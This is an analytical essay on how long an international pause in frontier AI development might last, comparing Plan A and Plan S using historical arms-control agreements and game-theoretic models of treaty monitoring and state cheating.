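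The same critic thought the race probably wouldn't restart for a very long time after such a serious step, and hoped that a century of peace might bring the great powers as close as France and Germany are now. A Plan A author was open to the idea but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

A forecaster can check whether these views are consistent with the estimates of a pause beginning by multiplying the two probabilities. Alexander's 40% chance of a pause, times the 14% chance of it lasting thirty years at the steady rate, gives about 6%. The 3–15% that five of Plan A's authors gave their plan becomes roughly 0.4–2%. If the risk falls over time instead, the results are 10% and about 1–4%.

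The previous section's informal guess of a 3% chance that a pause lasts more than three decades is between the two steady-rate results. It would imply a 21% chance that a pause begins if the risk stays steady, or 12% if the risk falls over time. The multiplication is rough, because Alexander's 40% covers only well-designed pauses and Plan A isn't meant to last thirty years. It assumes an agreement as fragile as Plan A that both governments keep trying to extend.

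### Should a pause use its time quickly?

Supporters of Plan A think the risk of decline is a reason to keep building better AI, carefully, while the agreement lasts, so that the AI can help researchers with alignment before the agreement fails. A one-in-three chance of failure within five years is already a strong reason not to leave the important work until year twenty. The comment thread *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* therefore understates the main case for Plan A when it describes it as the claim that a ban on all AI progress can't last for millennia.

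One Plan A author also thinks alignment might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. If so, every pause in the table would be far too short unless AI did most of the work. This author gives a 95% chance of a great future after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of a slowdown that caps computing power with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown.

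Those figures assume that each slowdown lasts its full ten years. If Plan A has a 52% chance of lasting that long, and a failed deal is no better than no deal, its score drops from 95% to 59%. That is still higher than the score for a plain slowdown that is certain to last. Even if a failed Plan A left no chance of a great future, perhaps because of the extra computing power, its score would be 49%, about the same as the plain slowdown's. This author's case for Plan A depends less on the risk of decline than on the belief that AI can do most of the alignment research. The forecaster who gave the five-year estimate puts more weight on the risk of decline, and says that if that risk were very low, the two plans would be close in value, with Plan S possibly better.

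Critics on the Plan S side doubt that AI would be so useful. One argued that alignment research isn't limited by the things AI systems are good at now or will be soon. In that case, Plan A takes on the danger of building AI that matches top experts and gets little in return. The same critic agreed that breakdown is a big problem but didn't think moving closer to dangerous capabilities would help.

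The two camps also disagree about which agreement would last longer. The forecaster who gave the five-year estimate guesses, without much confidence, that decline is more likely under Plan S, because the better AI available under Plan A would let governments develop technologies that stabilise the deal. People would also have more to lose if Plan A collapsed, since Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth roughly doubling every year during its slowdown. Supporters of Plan S reply that "don't train new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it's a good idea" is a much simpler rule to keep than Plan A, which would require governments to judge safety cases continuously while the companies kept up their momentum. One supporter thought the world would need several years of halt, rather than the roughly one year in Plan A, before it treated training a new AI as dangerous.

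Plan S probably has the better argument on simplicity. Once governments have allowed some progress, they have no obvious place to stop, and each new request from a company reopens the negotiation. But Plan S offers no comparable reason for people to stay patient after ten years of a halt that has brought them few benefits.

Some people want a much longer pause so that humans can become more intelligent before they build superintelligence. One researcher in the field thinks that germline engineering, which changes the genes a child is born with, is quite likely to work within a couple of decades, but the children would then have to grow up. A Plan A author replied that a large rise in intelligence across the whole population would take at least 40 years even if everything went extremely fast, and was very unlikely even in 60. An agreement with the steady 6.5% risk would have about a 2% chance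 of lasting 60 years, and one with the falling risk about 8%. A small group of unusually able people could arrive sooner, but the author wasn't sure they would want to hold AI back, since many of the people now racing to build it are very intelligent.

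## What do past arms agreements and moratoria suggest?

Governments have agreed several times to stop building or testing weapons they valued, and the durations of those agreements offer a check on the forecasters' estimates. The table lists nine well-known cases, with durations counted from the day each agreement took effect. One of them, the Montreal Protocol, is an environmental treaty, but it also made countries give up something profitable.

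| Agreement | Took effect | Ended | Years | Who ended it and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | 31 Oct 1958 | 1 Sept 1961 | 2.8 | The Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis |
| Washington Naval Treaty (warships) | 17 Aug 1923 | 31 Dec 1936 | 13.4 | Japan wanted a fleet as large as America's or Britain's |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 3 Oct 1972 | 13 June 2002 | 29.7 | The US wanted to build missile defences |
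| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1 June 1988 | 2 Aug 2019 | 31.2 | The US withdrew, citing a banned Russian missile |
| Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) | 18 Oct 2015 | 8 May 2018 | 2.6 | The US withdrew, calling the deal too weak |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 5 Feb 2011 | 5 Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Expired; Russia had suspended it in 2023 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 Mar 1970 | In force | 56.8 | |
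| Biological Weapons Convention | 26 Mar 1975 | In force | 51.7 | |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-destroying chemicals) | 1 Jan 1989 | In force | 37.9 | |

Of the agreements considered here, only the INF Treaty ended mainly over an alleged violation. Japan announced its withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, the Soviet Union ended its nuclear test moratorium in 1961, and the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In each case the other parties were broadly complying, so better inspections would not have prevented these withdrawals.

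Some of the end dates are debatable. Iran stayed within the JCPOA's limits for about a year after the United States left. New START lost its inspections long before it expired, but Russia and the United States both said they would keep to its numerical limits until February 2026, according to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* of the treaty. Russia then offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired without an American reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

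The Washington treaty barred five naval powers from starting new battleships for ten years from November 1921, with a few listed exceptions (British Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924). The pause held, and in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended it to 1936. But the treaty capped Japan's battleship tonnage at 60% of the American figure, which Japan came to resent. The US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) described the dispute as one over whether countries should have equality of armament, as Japan wanted, or equality of security. The treaty also limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built many of them. A cap on training compute would leave a similar gap, because developers could still improve their algorithms.

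### A rough base rate

If every agreement faced the same constant risk, the simplest estimate of the yearly hazard rate would be the number of endings divided by the total years in force. The six agreements that ended lasted about 95 years between them, so

6 ÷ 95 = 6.3% a year

and the chance of ending within ten years is 1 − *e*^(−0.63), or about 47%. That is almost identical to the AI Futures Project's 48% for Plan A, but it doesn't confirm it. A sample made up entirely of agreements that ended is bound to make agreements look fragile. The three survivors add about 146 years and no endings, which brings the rate down to 6 in 241, or 2.5% a year, and the ten-year risk to 22%.

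Other choices give other answers:

| Which cases count | Endings | Years in force | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six that ended | 6 | 95 | 6.3% | 47% |
| All nine | 6 | 241 | 2.5% | 22% |
| All nine, treating the Biological Weapons Convention as a failure from the start | 7 | 189 | 3.7% | 31% |
| The three Washington–Moscow treaties | 3 | 76 | 4.0% | 33% |
| The seven ratified treaties | 4 | 236 | 1.7% | 16% |

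The choice of reference class, the group of cases a forecaster treats as comparable, can triple the estimate here. The cases were also chosen because they are famous. Adding the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in force since 1963, would reduce the ten-year risk for the whole group from 22% to 18%. Even if the first six cases were a random sample of agreements with a constant risk of ending, six endings would only narrow the ten-year risk to between roughly 24% and 67%. The calculation illustrates how base rates work, and using any of these percentages in a forecast without adjustment would be a mistake.

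The estimated rate at which agreements end also depends on how renewals are counted. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that treaties can't last forever, since the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years. Those treaties were a series, which Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) lists as START I, which ran until 2009, a looser treaty in force from 2003 to 2011, and then New START. If the series counts as a single arrangement, it ended once in about three decades, or roughly 3% a year. Counting each treaty separately gives three endings, two of which led to a replacement. An AI pause that governments renegotiated every few years would raise the same question.

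The treaties in the Washington–Moscow row are probably the closest match for a US–China pause, because two rivals made them and either could end them alone. The three agreements that have survived include nearly every country, so one country's withdrawal can't end them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the treaty remained in force.

The two agreements without a ratified treaty both ended within three years. The moratorium was a set of parallel promises, and the JCPOA was a political commitment that President Obama never sent to the Senate. None of the other seven ended in its first thirteen years. This fits the idea that the risk of collapse is greatest early on, but the informality of the two agreements could explain it just as well. An American president might choose an informal AI deal because it is faster to make, but the next president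 could drop it more easily.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium is the nearest precedent for a pause that begins with promises and leaves verification for later. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces its origins to public fear of radioactive fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the others did. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests before talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November.

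The talks stalled over inspections. American officials worried that they couldn't tell a small underground test from an earthquake. In the early 1960s they usually asked for 20 site visits a year, and later lowered that to between eight and ten. The Soviet Union would accept two or three at most. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

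In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said that the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons would end on 31 December. The United States would then be free to resume testing, but would announce it first. Weapons research would continue in the meantime. For its last twenty months, the moratorium depended on neither side wanting to be the first to resume testing.

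The American and Soviet militaries were both pressing to resume testing. By July 1961 the American public favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September, during a confrontation over West Berlin. In a 1962 address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House), President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months and then carried out more than 40 tests in two months, though the JFK Library counts 31.

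The United States tested underground within weeks of the Soviet Union resuming tests, but didn't return to atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. Kennedy had tried diplomacy first, and preparations took time. He said the country couldn't have stayed ready because, in a free society, top scientists won't keep working on an experiment that may never happen, and large laboratories can't stay on standby in case another country breaks its word. He vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

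American AI companies would face the same difficulty during a long halt, because their best researchers would leave for other work while a government planning to break out could keep its team together. The delay would also be more dangerous than it was with nuclear testing. Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet test series had not by itself given Moscow nuclear superiority, and both countries already had arsenals that could deter an attack. If AI could improve itself as quickly as Plan A's figures suggest, an eight-month delay might be far too long.

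After their testing moratorium collapsed, the United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, making up for much of the lost time. In August 1963, they and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allows underground tests, which the three governments couldn't agree how to verify. A broken AI pause might likewise lead to a narrower deal that is easier to check.

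### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect. It had helped write the treaty and was one of three governments responsible for administering it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

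In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but couldn't prove anything, since the convention has no inspectors. The full extent of the programme began to emerge only in 1989, when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

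No country left the treaty during those years, so an estimate based only on open breakdowns would count the treaty as a complete success. The case also weakens the argument that a large secret project is bound to leak. In a police state, a programme with a huge staff stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory and nobody had the right to inspect the sites. A big AI data centre would be harder to disguise, though a small group working on algorithms might be easier to hide.

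### Why the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so staying out meant losing access to suppliers and customers. Richer members paid into a fund from 1990 to cover developing countries' costs, and developing countries also had ten extra years to comply. Chemical companies such as DuPont had the most to lose from a ban, but they could sell substitutes for CFCs.

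Some producers still violated the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the agreement bans, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The violation damaged the agreement but didn't end it, partly because outsiders could measure the gas without anyone's permission and partly because the government had little reason to protect the factories.

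An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade measures by letting only members buy advanced chips. Substitutes are more of a problem. Companies could keep selling existing models during a pause, but investors have paid for more powerful future models, and nothing now on sale replaces those. The industry is also larger. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a possible treaty, Scher (2025) guessed that the AI industry was about thirty times larger than the CFC industry. Scher also compared the roughly $10 billion CFC market with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, but that comparison mixes a market's size with a company's total worth.

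### Inspections that reveal too much

Most arms races never produce an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a country could let in enough inspectors to prove it was complying, and both sides would save the cost of the weapons. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own country win a war.

Their model has one country, A, monitoring another, B, which could arm in secret. In each period, a secret effort costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ. Success is worth *G* to B, compared with being caught and punished. *S* is what the two countries together gain from having a deal, and therefore the most A can offer B for complying and take away for cheating. Ignoring a small discount for delay, B can be trusted to comply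 if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward B stands to lose multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either when the weapons appear or when monitors catch the effort first. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. For illustration, suppose that *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, A has to detect about 22% of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20%, A has to detect about 63%, so a technology that lets a cheat succeed faster needs much closer monitoring.

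But B will accept only so much monitoring. If B reveals too much, A may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if A can be reassured with less openness than the most B can safely allow. In the model, the two sides always reach a deal when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, no matter how tempting it is to cheat.

Governments have sometimes resisted arms inspections for reasons other than cheating. The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors, because spies could count battleships under construction. Limits on aircraft would have needed them, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers, and Britain refused partly to hide how far its stocks of war material had run down. Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices.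 The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. An AI pause could fail in a similar way if one government blocked inspectors for reasons unrelated to cheating and others assumed it was cheating.

The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance without giving inspectors unrestricted access. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The final approach included a sensor at a Soviet missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without exposing the design of the permitted ones. AI inspectors need an equivalent device that measures the size of a training run without revealing the model's weights or its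 military uses.

### Where AI is easier and where it is harder

Frontier AI falls between battleships and aircraft in how easily it can be monitored. Data centres are large and visible, and Scher estimates that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips. Activity inside a data centre is much harder to see. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that nuclear treaties relied on counting silos and missiles, while a software update can change what a system does without altering any hardware.

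In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Its military and civilian uses are so similar and so closely connected that inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. A coordinated pause avoids part of this difficulty because it bans all training above a certain level, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model was a weapon. They would still need to enter buildings that contain secrets.

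Only a few countries could plausibly build frontier AI soon, which makes a pause easier to negotiate and monitor than a treaty with 190 members, but also means that one country's departure could end the pause. Fear of losing control of AI could help keep countries in a pause. Scher points out that nuclear treaties had no equivalent, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage.

An AI pause probably has a higher yearly risk of ending than the 4% from the Washington–Moscow treaties, because a country could resume AI development faster than it could build battleships or missiles. A country leaving the Washington Naval Treaty had to give two years' notice and then spend years building ships. Even if an AI agreement required similar notice, a government could prepare its training run in advance and start it on chips it already owned. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides destroyed nearly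 2,700 missiles and would have had to manufacture new ones to replace them. Model weights can be copied onto ordinary storage devices, and researchers would still know the algorithms they had learned. AI also changes much more in ten years than shipbuilding or missile design did. The risk might not be higher if fear of AI gave both governments an unusually strong reason to stay.

### Would China cheat?

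Sceptics see the historical record as a warning. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy article that predicted lopsided compliance, cites Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. The article puts the chance of a treaty really limiting frontier AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero". It argues that inspectors can't check AI because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change in inventory. Smugglers and foreign cloud services already help Chinese buyers get round American chip controls.

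Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. According to Coe and Vaynman, British and French officials thought the intrusive inspections had worked while they lasted, and the British grew worried as the inspectors left in the 1920s. If the same is true of AI, inspections could catch Chinese cheating, but getting Washington to act on the findings would be harder.

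The point about legal briefs and phishing is a good objection to regulating how people use AI, but a weaker one to capping training, because inspectors would check the chips and the size of the training run. Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States deny China chips and chip-making tools, and suggest the resulting advantage could last five to ten years. But controls tight enough to hold China back on their own would also make it harder for China to run a secret project during a pause, while controls too leaky to support a treaty might not keep the United States ahead either.

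Chinese cheating was not the usual reason these agreements ended. China belongs to all three that survive and was a party to the JCPOA, and it has left none of them. The United States ended three of the six that are over, more than any other country, although it blamed Russian cheating for one. This is only modestly reassuring, because none of these agreements required China to give up anything as valuable as frontier AI.

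China's current position on nuclear weapons is less encouraging. Trump wants China to join a new treaty with the United States and Russia, but Outlook India reported in November 2026 that it was refusing because its arsenal is much smaller. China is also behind in AI, and might prefer to catch up before accepting limits. But an AI pause would stop the leading country from moving further ahead, while a nuclear cap at present levels could lock in China's disadvantage.

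## Does monitoring keep deterring cheating as computing power grows?

A pause can become harder to police even while both countries obey it. If they stop training better models but keep building data centres, a government that cheats in the third year has far more chips to use than it had in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly this weakens an agreement. In its main example, the two countries no longer find the agreement worth policing after about 19 months. Gan invented the payoffs used to calculate that figure, but the underlying mechanism does not depend on them.

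In the example, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI. The leader is then at the Automated Coder level, where AI does the engineering work of building AI. Both countries continue safety research and keep adding chips. Either can secretly resume development, and the other can respond only by restarting its own programme, so the agreement depends on how much time each has to detect the other's cheating.

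### How long does a cheating follower need?

A follower advances partly through its own research, which Gan treats at first as a constant speed *a*. It also learns from the leader, for instance by copying its algorithms or training on the outputs of its models. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stands still, the gap *G* changes at the rate

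d*G*/d*t* = −*a* − δ*G*

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ)*e*^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If *u* is 4, diffusion contributes four times as much.

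Catching up takes longer than the original lead because the follower runs out of things to copy. Gan bases the size of this effect on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up imply that *u* is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. With these values, the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

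The lead and the catch-up time are both judgments, and the split between copying and research is sensitive to them. If catching up takes twelve months, copying supplies 94% of the follower's initial progress when the lead is four months, but 58% when the lead is eight.

### Why the response window shrinks

In the full model, the follower's own research speeds up. Compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so the pace doubles every year. When this version is fitted to the same two estimates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

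While both sides respect a pause, the capability gap between them stays the same. But a follower that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up with the paused leader sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after a year and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. As long as compute keeps growing, the catch-up time falls towards zero.

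The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. As this window shrinks, a monitoring system that was good enough at the beginning can fail even if it still detects cheating just as quickly. Suppose inspectors reliably find a secret programme within ten months. If the follower cheats at the start, the leader finds out with two months to spare. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it will have overtaken the leader by the time the inspectors report.

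### What deterrence costs

Gan then asks whether both governments would choose to comply. Each country's payoff is its chance of avoiding a catastrophe times the value of what it would then have, minus its costs. Survival is worth 1 and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2.

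| What happens | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| A country cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 for the cheat | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| A country waits while the other advances | 0.6 for the one waiting | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring, each would do even better by cheating. If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other ends its pause too, because racing has a higher payoff (1.0) than waiting (0.6). The cheating country then also gets 1.0.

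Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that monitors miss the programme until it is too late is *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

which rearranges to

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

So halving the window doubles the monitoring that the countries need.

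Monitoring costs each country 27*m* in the example, and a country will accept that cost only if it is no more than the gain from a pause over a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. That limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating and be worth its cost only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

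| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither government would want to pay for it. In the model, the agreement therefore ends when the governments review its cost, even if no one has cheated. Real governments might instead keep the agreement and let the monitoring fall behind, which would be impairment rather than breakdown.

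### What moves the date

The table shows the last month at which the agreement still works when Gan changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
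| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 61% of its progress from diffusion, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
| Follower relies entirely on its own research | Never works |
| Leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |

The figure for half-price monitoring is the end of the model's range. The example assumes a 36-month pause, and anyone who started cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

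Safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If it matched the leader, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about a third in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk brings it to 6.8% and raises the payoff from a mutual pause to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat, both will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. Verifying the safety research would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer unless that cost rises by more than 27%.

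Each month the leader takes to restart shortens its response window by a month. If the window starts at 12 months and the agreement requires 6.89, a leader that took more than about five months to restart couldn't support the agreement even on its first day. The United States took almost eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961. Restarting an AI training run should be faster if the chips are already in place, but it would depend on the researchers still being there.

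A follower with more computing power is harder to deter because it relies less on copying. Its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and it benefits from every new chip. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up 4.4 months after the pause starts. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the required window would be 3.45 months, which is less than 4.4, so an agreement between these two could at least begin.

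China looks stronger than the follower in Gan's main example, whose own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. According to the Plan A figures that Forethought cites, China would have about a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal. If Chinese researchers used it as well as American ones, China's own research would run at about 32% of the American pace, compared with 13% for the follower in the example. That falls between the two rows with less diffusion and would move the last workable month to around month 6.

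### What this means for Plan A's five-year halt

Plan A's second halt, from 2035 to 2040, is far longer than 18.9 months, but compute would grow more slowly than Gan assumes. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a cap that lets computing power double only once a year. Forethought quotes the Plan A supplement, in which computing power doubles every one to three years between 2034 and 2040.

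By month 18.9 of the main example, compute has grown about ninefold. At Plan A's rates, the same growth would take between three and nine and a half years, with a midpoint of nearly five. This conversion is rough because slower growth also changes how quickly a follower advances once it starts cheating, but it suggests that capping chip growth could stretch the example's 19 months to roughly the length of the halt.

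That conversion assumes a follower six months behind, though, and Plan A would do away with the gap by publishing algorithms and raising the limit on both countries together. Between equals, a cheat is ahead as soon as it starts, so Gan measures the window differently. A breakout counts as decisive once the cheat has advanced as far as a full-speed programme would in its first Δ months. The last workable month is then

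*d* = (1/γ) × ln[(*e*^(γΔ) − 1)/(*e*^(γ*w*) − 1)]

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity and *w* is the required window of 6.89 months. If a twelve-month lead is decisive, Gan's assumptions give month 12.4. If a six-month lead is enough, the agreement never works, because the window is too short from the beginning.

If compute grows at Plan A's slower rates and a decisive lead is twelve months, the same formula gives month 22 for doubling every year and month 60 for doubling every three years. An agreement between equals would last the full five years only at the slowest growth rate in Plan A's range.

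Even this may be too generous, because Plan A's long halt would begin in a much more dangerous position. Gan's example stops both countries at Automated Coder, whereas Plan A's halt comes when AI matches or beats the best human experts, which is where Gan's model ends. Gan assumes that research at that level goes ten times as fast for the same compute, and by 2035 the world would have over a hundred times as much compute as in 2030.

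The window could then shrink to two weeks or less, which is how long Forethought's figures imply an intelligence explosion would take under Plan A. In Gan's game, a two-week window would need about 15 times as much monitoring as the countries are willing to buy, and a one-day window about 200 times as much. Forethought reaches a similar conclusion without the game, and worries that detection could come too late if it took several days.

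Governments could extend Plan A's halt beyond 2040, but Gan's model suggests each extension would be harder to police than the last unless computing power stopped growing.

Plan A calls for the two countries to respond to cheating by destroying each other's chips, which is harsher than a restart. If a cheat who was caught ended up with nothing, instead of the 1.0 from a race, the required window in the main example would fall from 6.89 to about 4.4 months, and the agreement would last until roughly month 30. But it would be hard to get a government to carry out the threat. When the two countries have the same payoffs, the victim will choose destruction only if it prefers that to racing. The cheat would then prefer it too, so the threat would deter less than a restart does. Forethought also doubts that either government would go through with it, and suggests letting automated systems make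 the decision.

### Buying a longer window at the start

Governments could also halt AI development earlier, so that a cheat would have further to go. The online essay *AI breakout time* (2026) proposes setting the limit this way, following the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay recommends a breakout time of two to three years, meaning the time needed to get from the best permitted model to one that could improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack.

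The long target leaves room for error, because AI progress speeds up as models improve, which makes breakout time harder to estimate than it is for uranium. The essay favors aiming for three years because an overestimate might still leave one year, while aiming for one year might leave only four months. Reaching the target would probably mean destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6, according to the essay. If a better training method later leaked, the overseers would lower the permitted level again or cut the number of chips that anyone could hold.

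Under Gan's formula for equal rivals, an agreement with a breakout time of two to three years would stay workable for about 31 to 46 months if compute doubled every six months, and for 52 to 73 months if it doubled every year. With Gan's payoffs, an early halt combined with slow chip growth could therefore keep an agreement workable for five years, but neither would be enough alone.

In Gan's model, only chip growth makes later breakouts faster, so a complete freeze on chips would stop them from getting faster. Forethought suggests banning new data centres and chip factories while letting better software raise capability slowly. In *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), one of the plan's writers is open to a version that mainly limits compute, and thinks it would be easier to enforce. In practice, breakouts would probably still get faster, but slowly, since better algorithms also let a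 cheat do more with the same chips.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, but the last workable month depends heavily on them. If control of AI is worth 3 instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, that month moves from 18.9 to about 30. If control is worth 6, it moves to about 12. A change of government could easily shift how much a country values control by that much.

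The cost of monitoring is just as uncertain. At the start of the example, monitoring already consumes 57% of what each country gains from avoiding a race. That seems far too high if the cost is mainly equipment. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, the required window would be about three weeks, and the follower's catch-up time in the main example would take more than five years to fall that low.

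But the biggest drawback of inspection may be that inspectors learn secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue about arms control in general. Gan's price covers only resources. Cheaper sensors wouldn't help much if a government mainly objected to letting foreigners into its data centres.

Monitoring can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring that deters it, a country that cheated would succeed about 68% of the time, but the 32% chance of ending up in a race is just enough to put it off. At the start of the pause, even the most monitoring that the countries would pay for has only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. They would need about three and a half times that much to hold a cheat's chance of success to 10%. So a government that valued winning slightly more than its rival realised would have good odds of succeeding if it cheated.

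A follower may also gain little by catching up. If it starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader. But the leader still reaches expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead. The payoff of 3.2 therefore makes sense only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example if a country could use it to disable its rival's programme.

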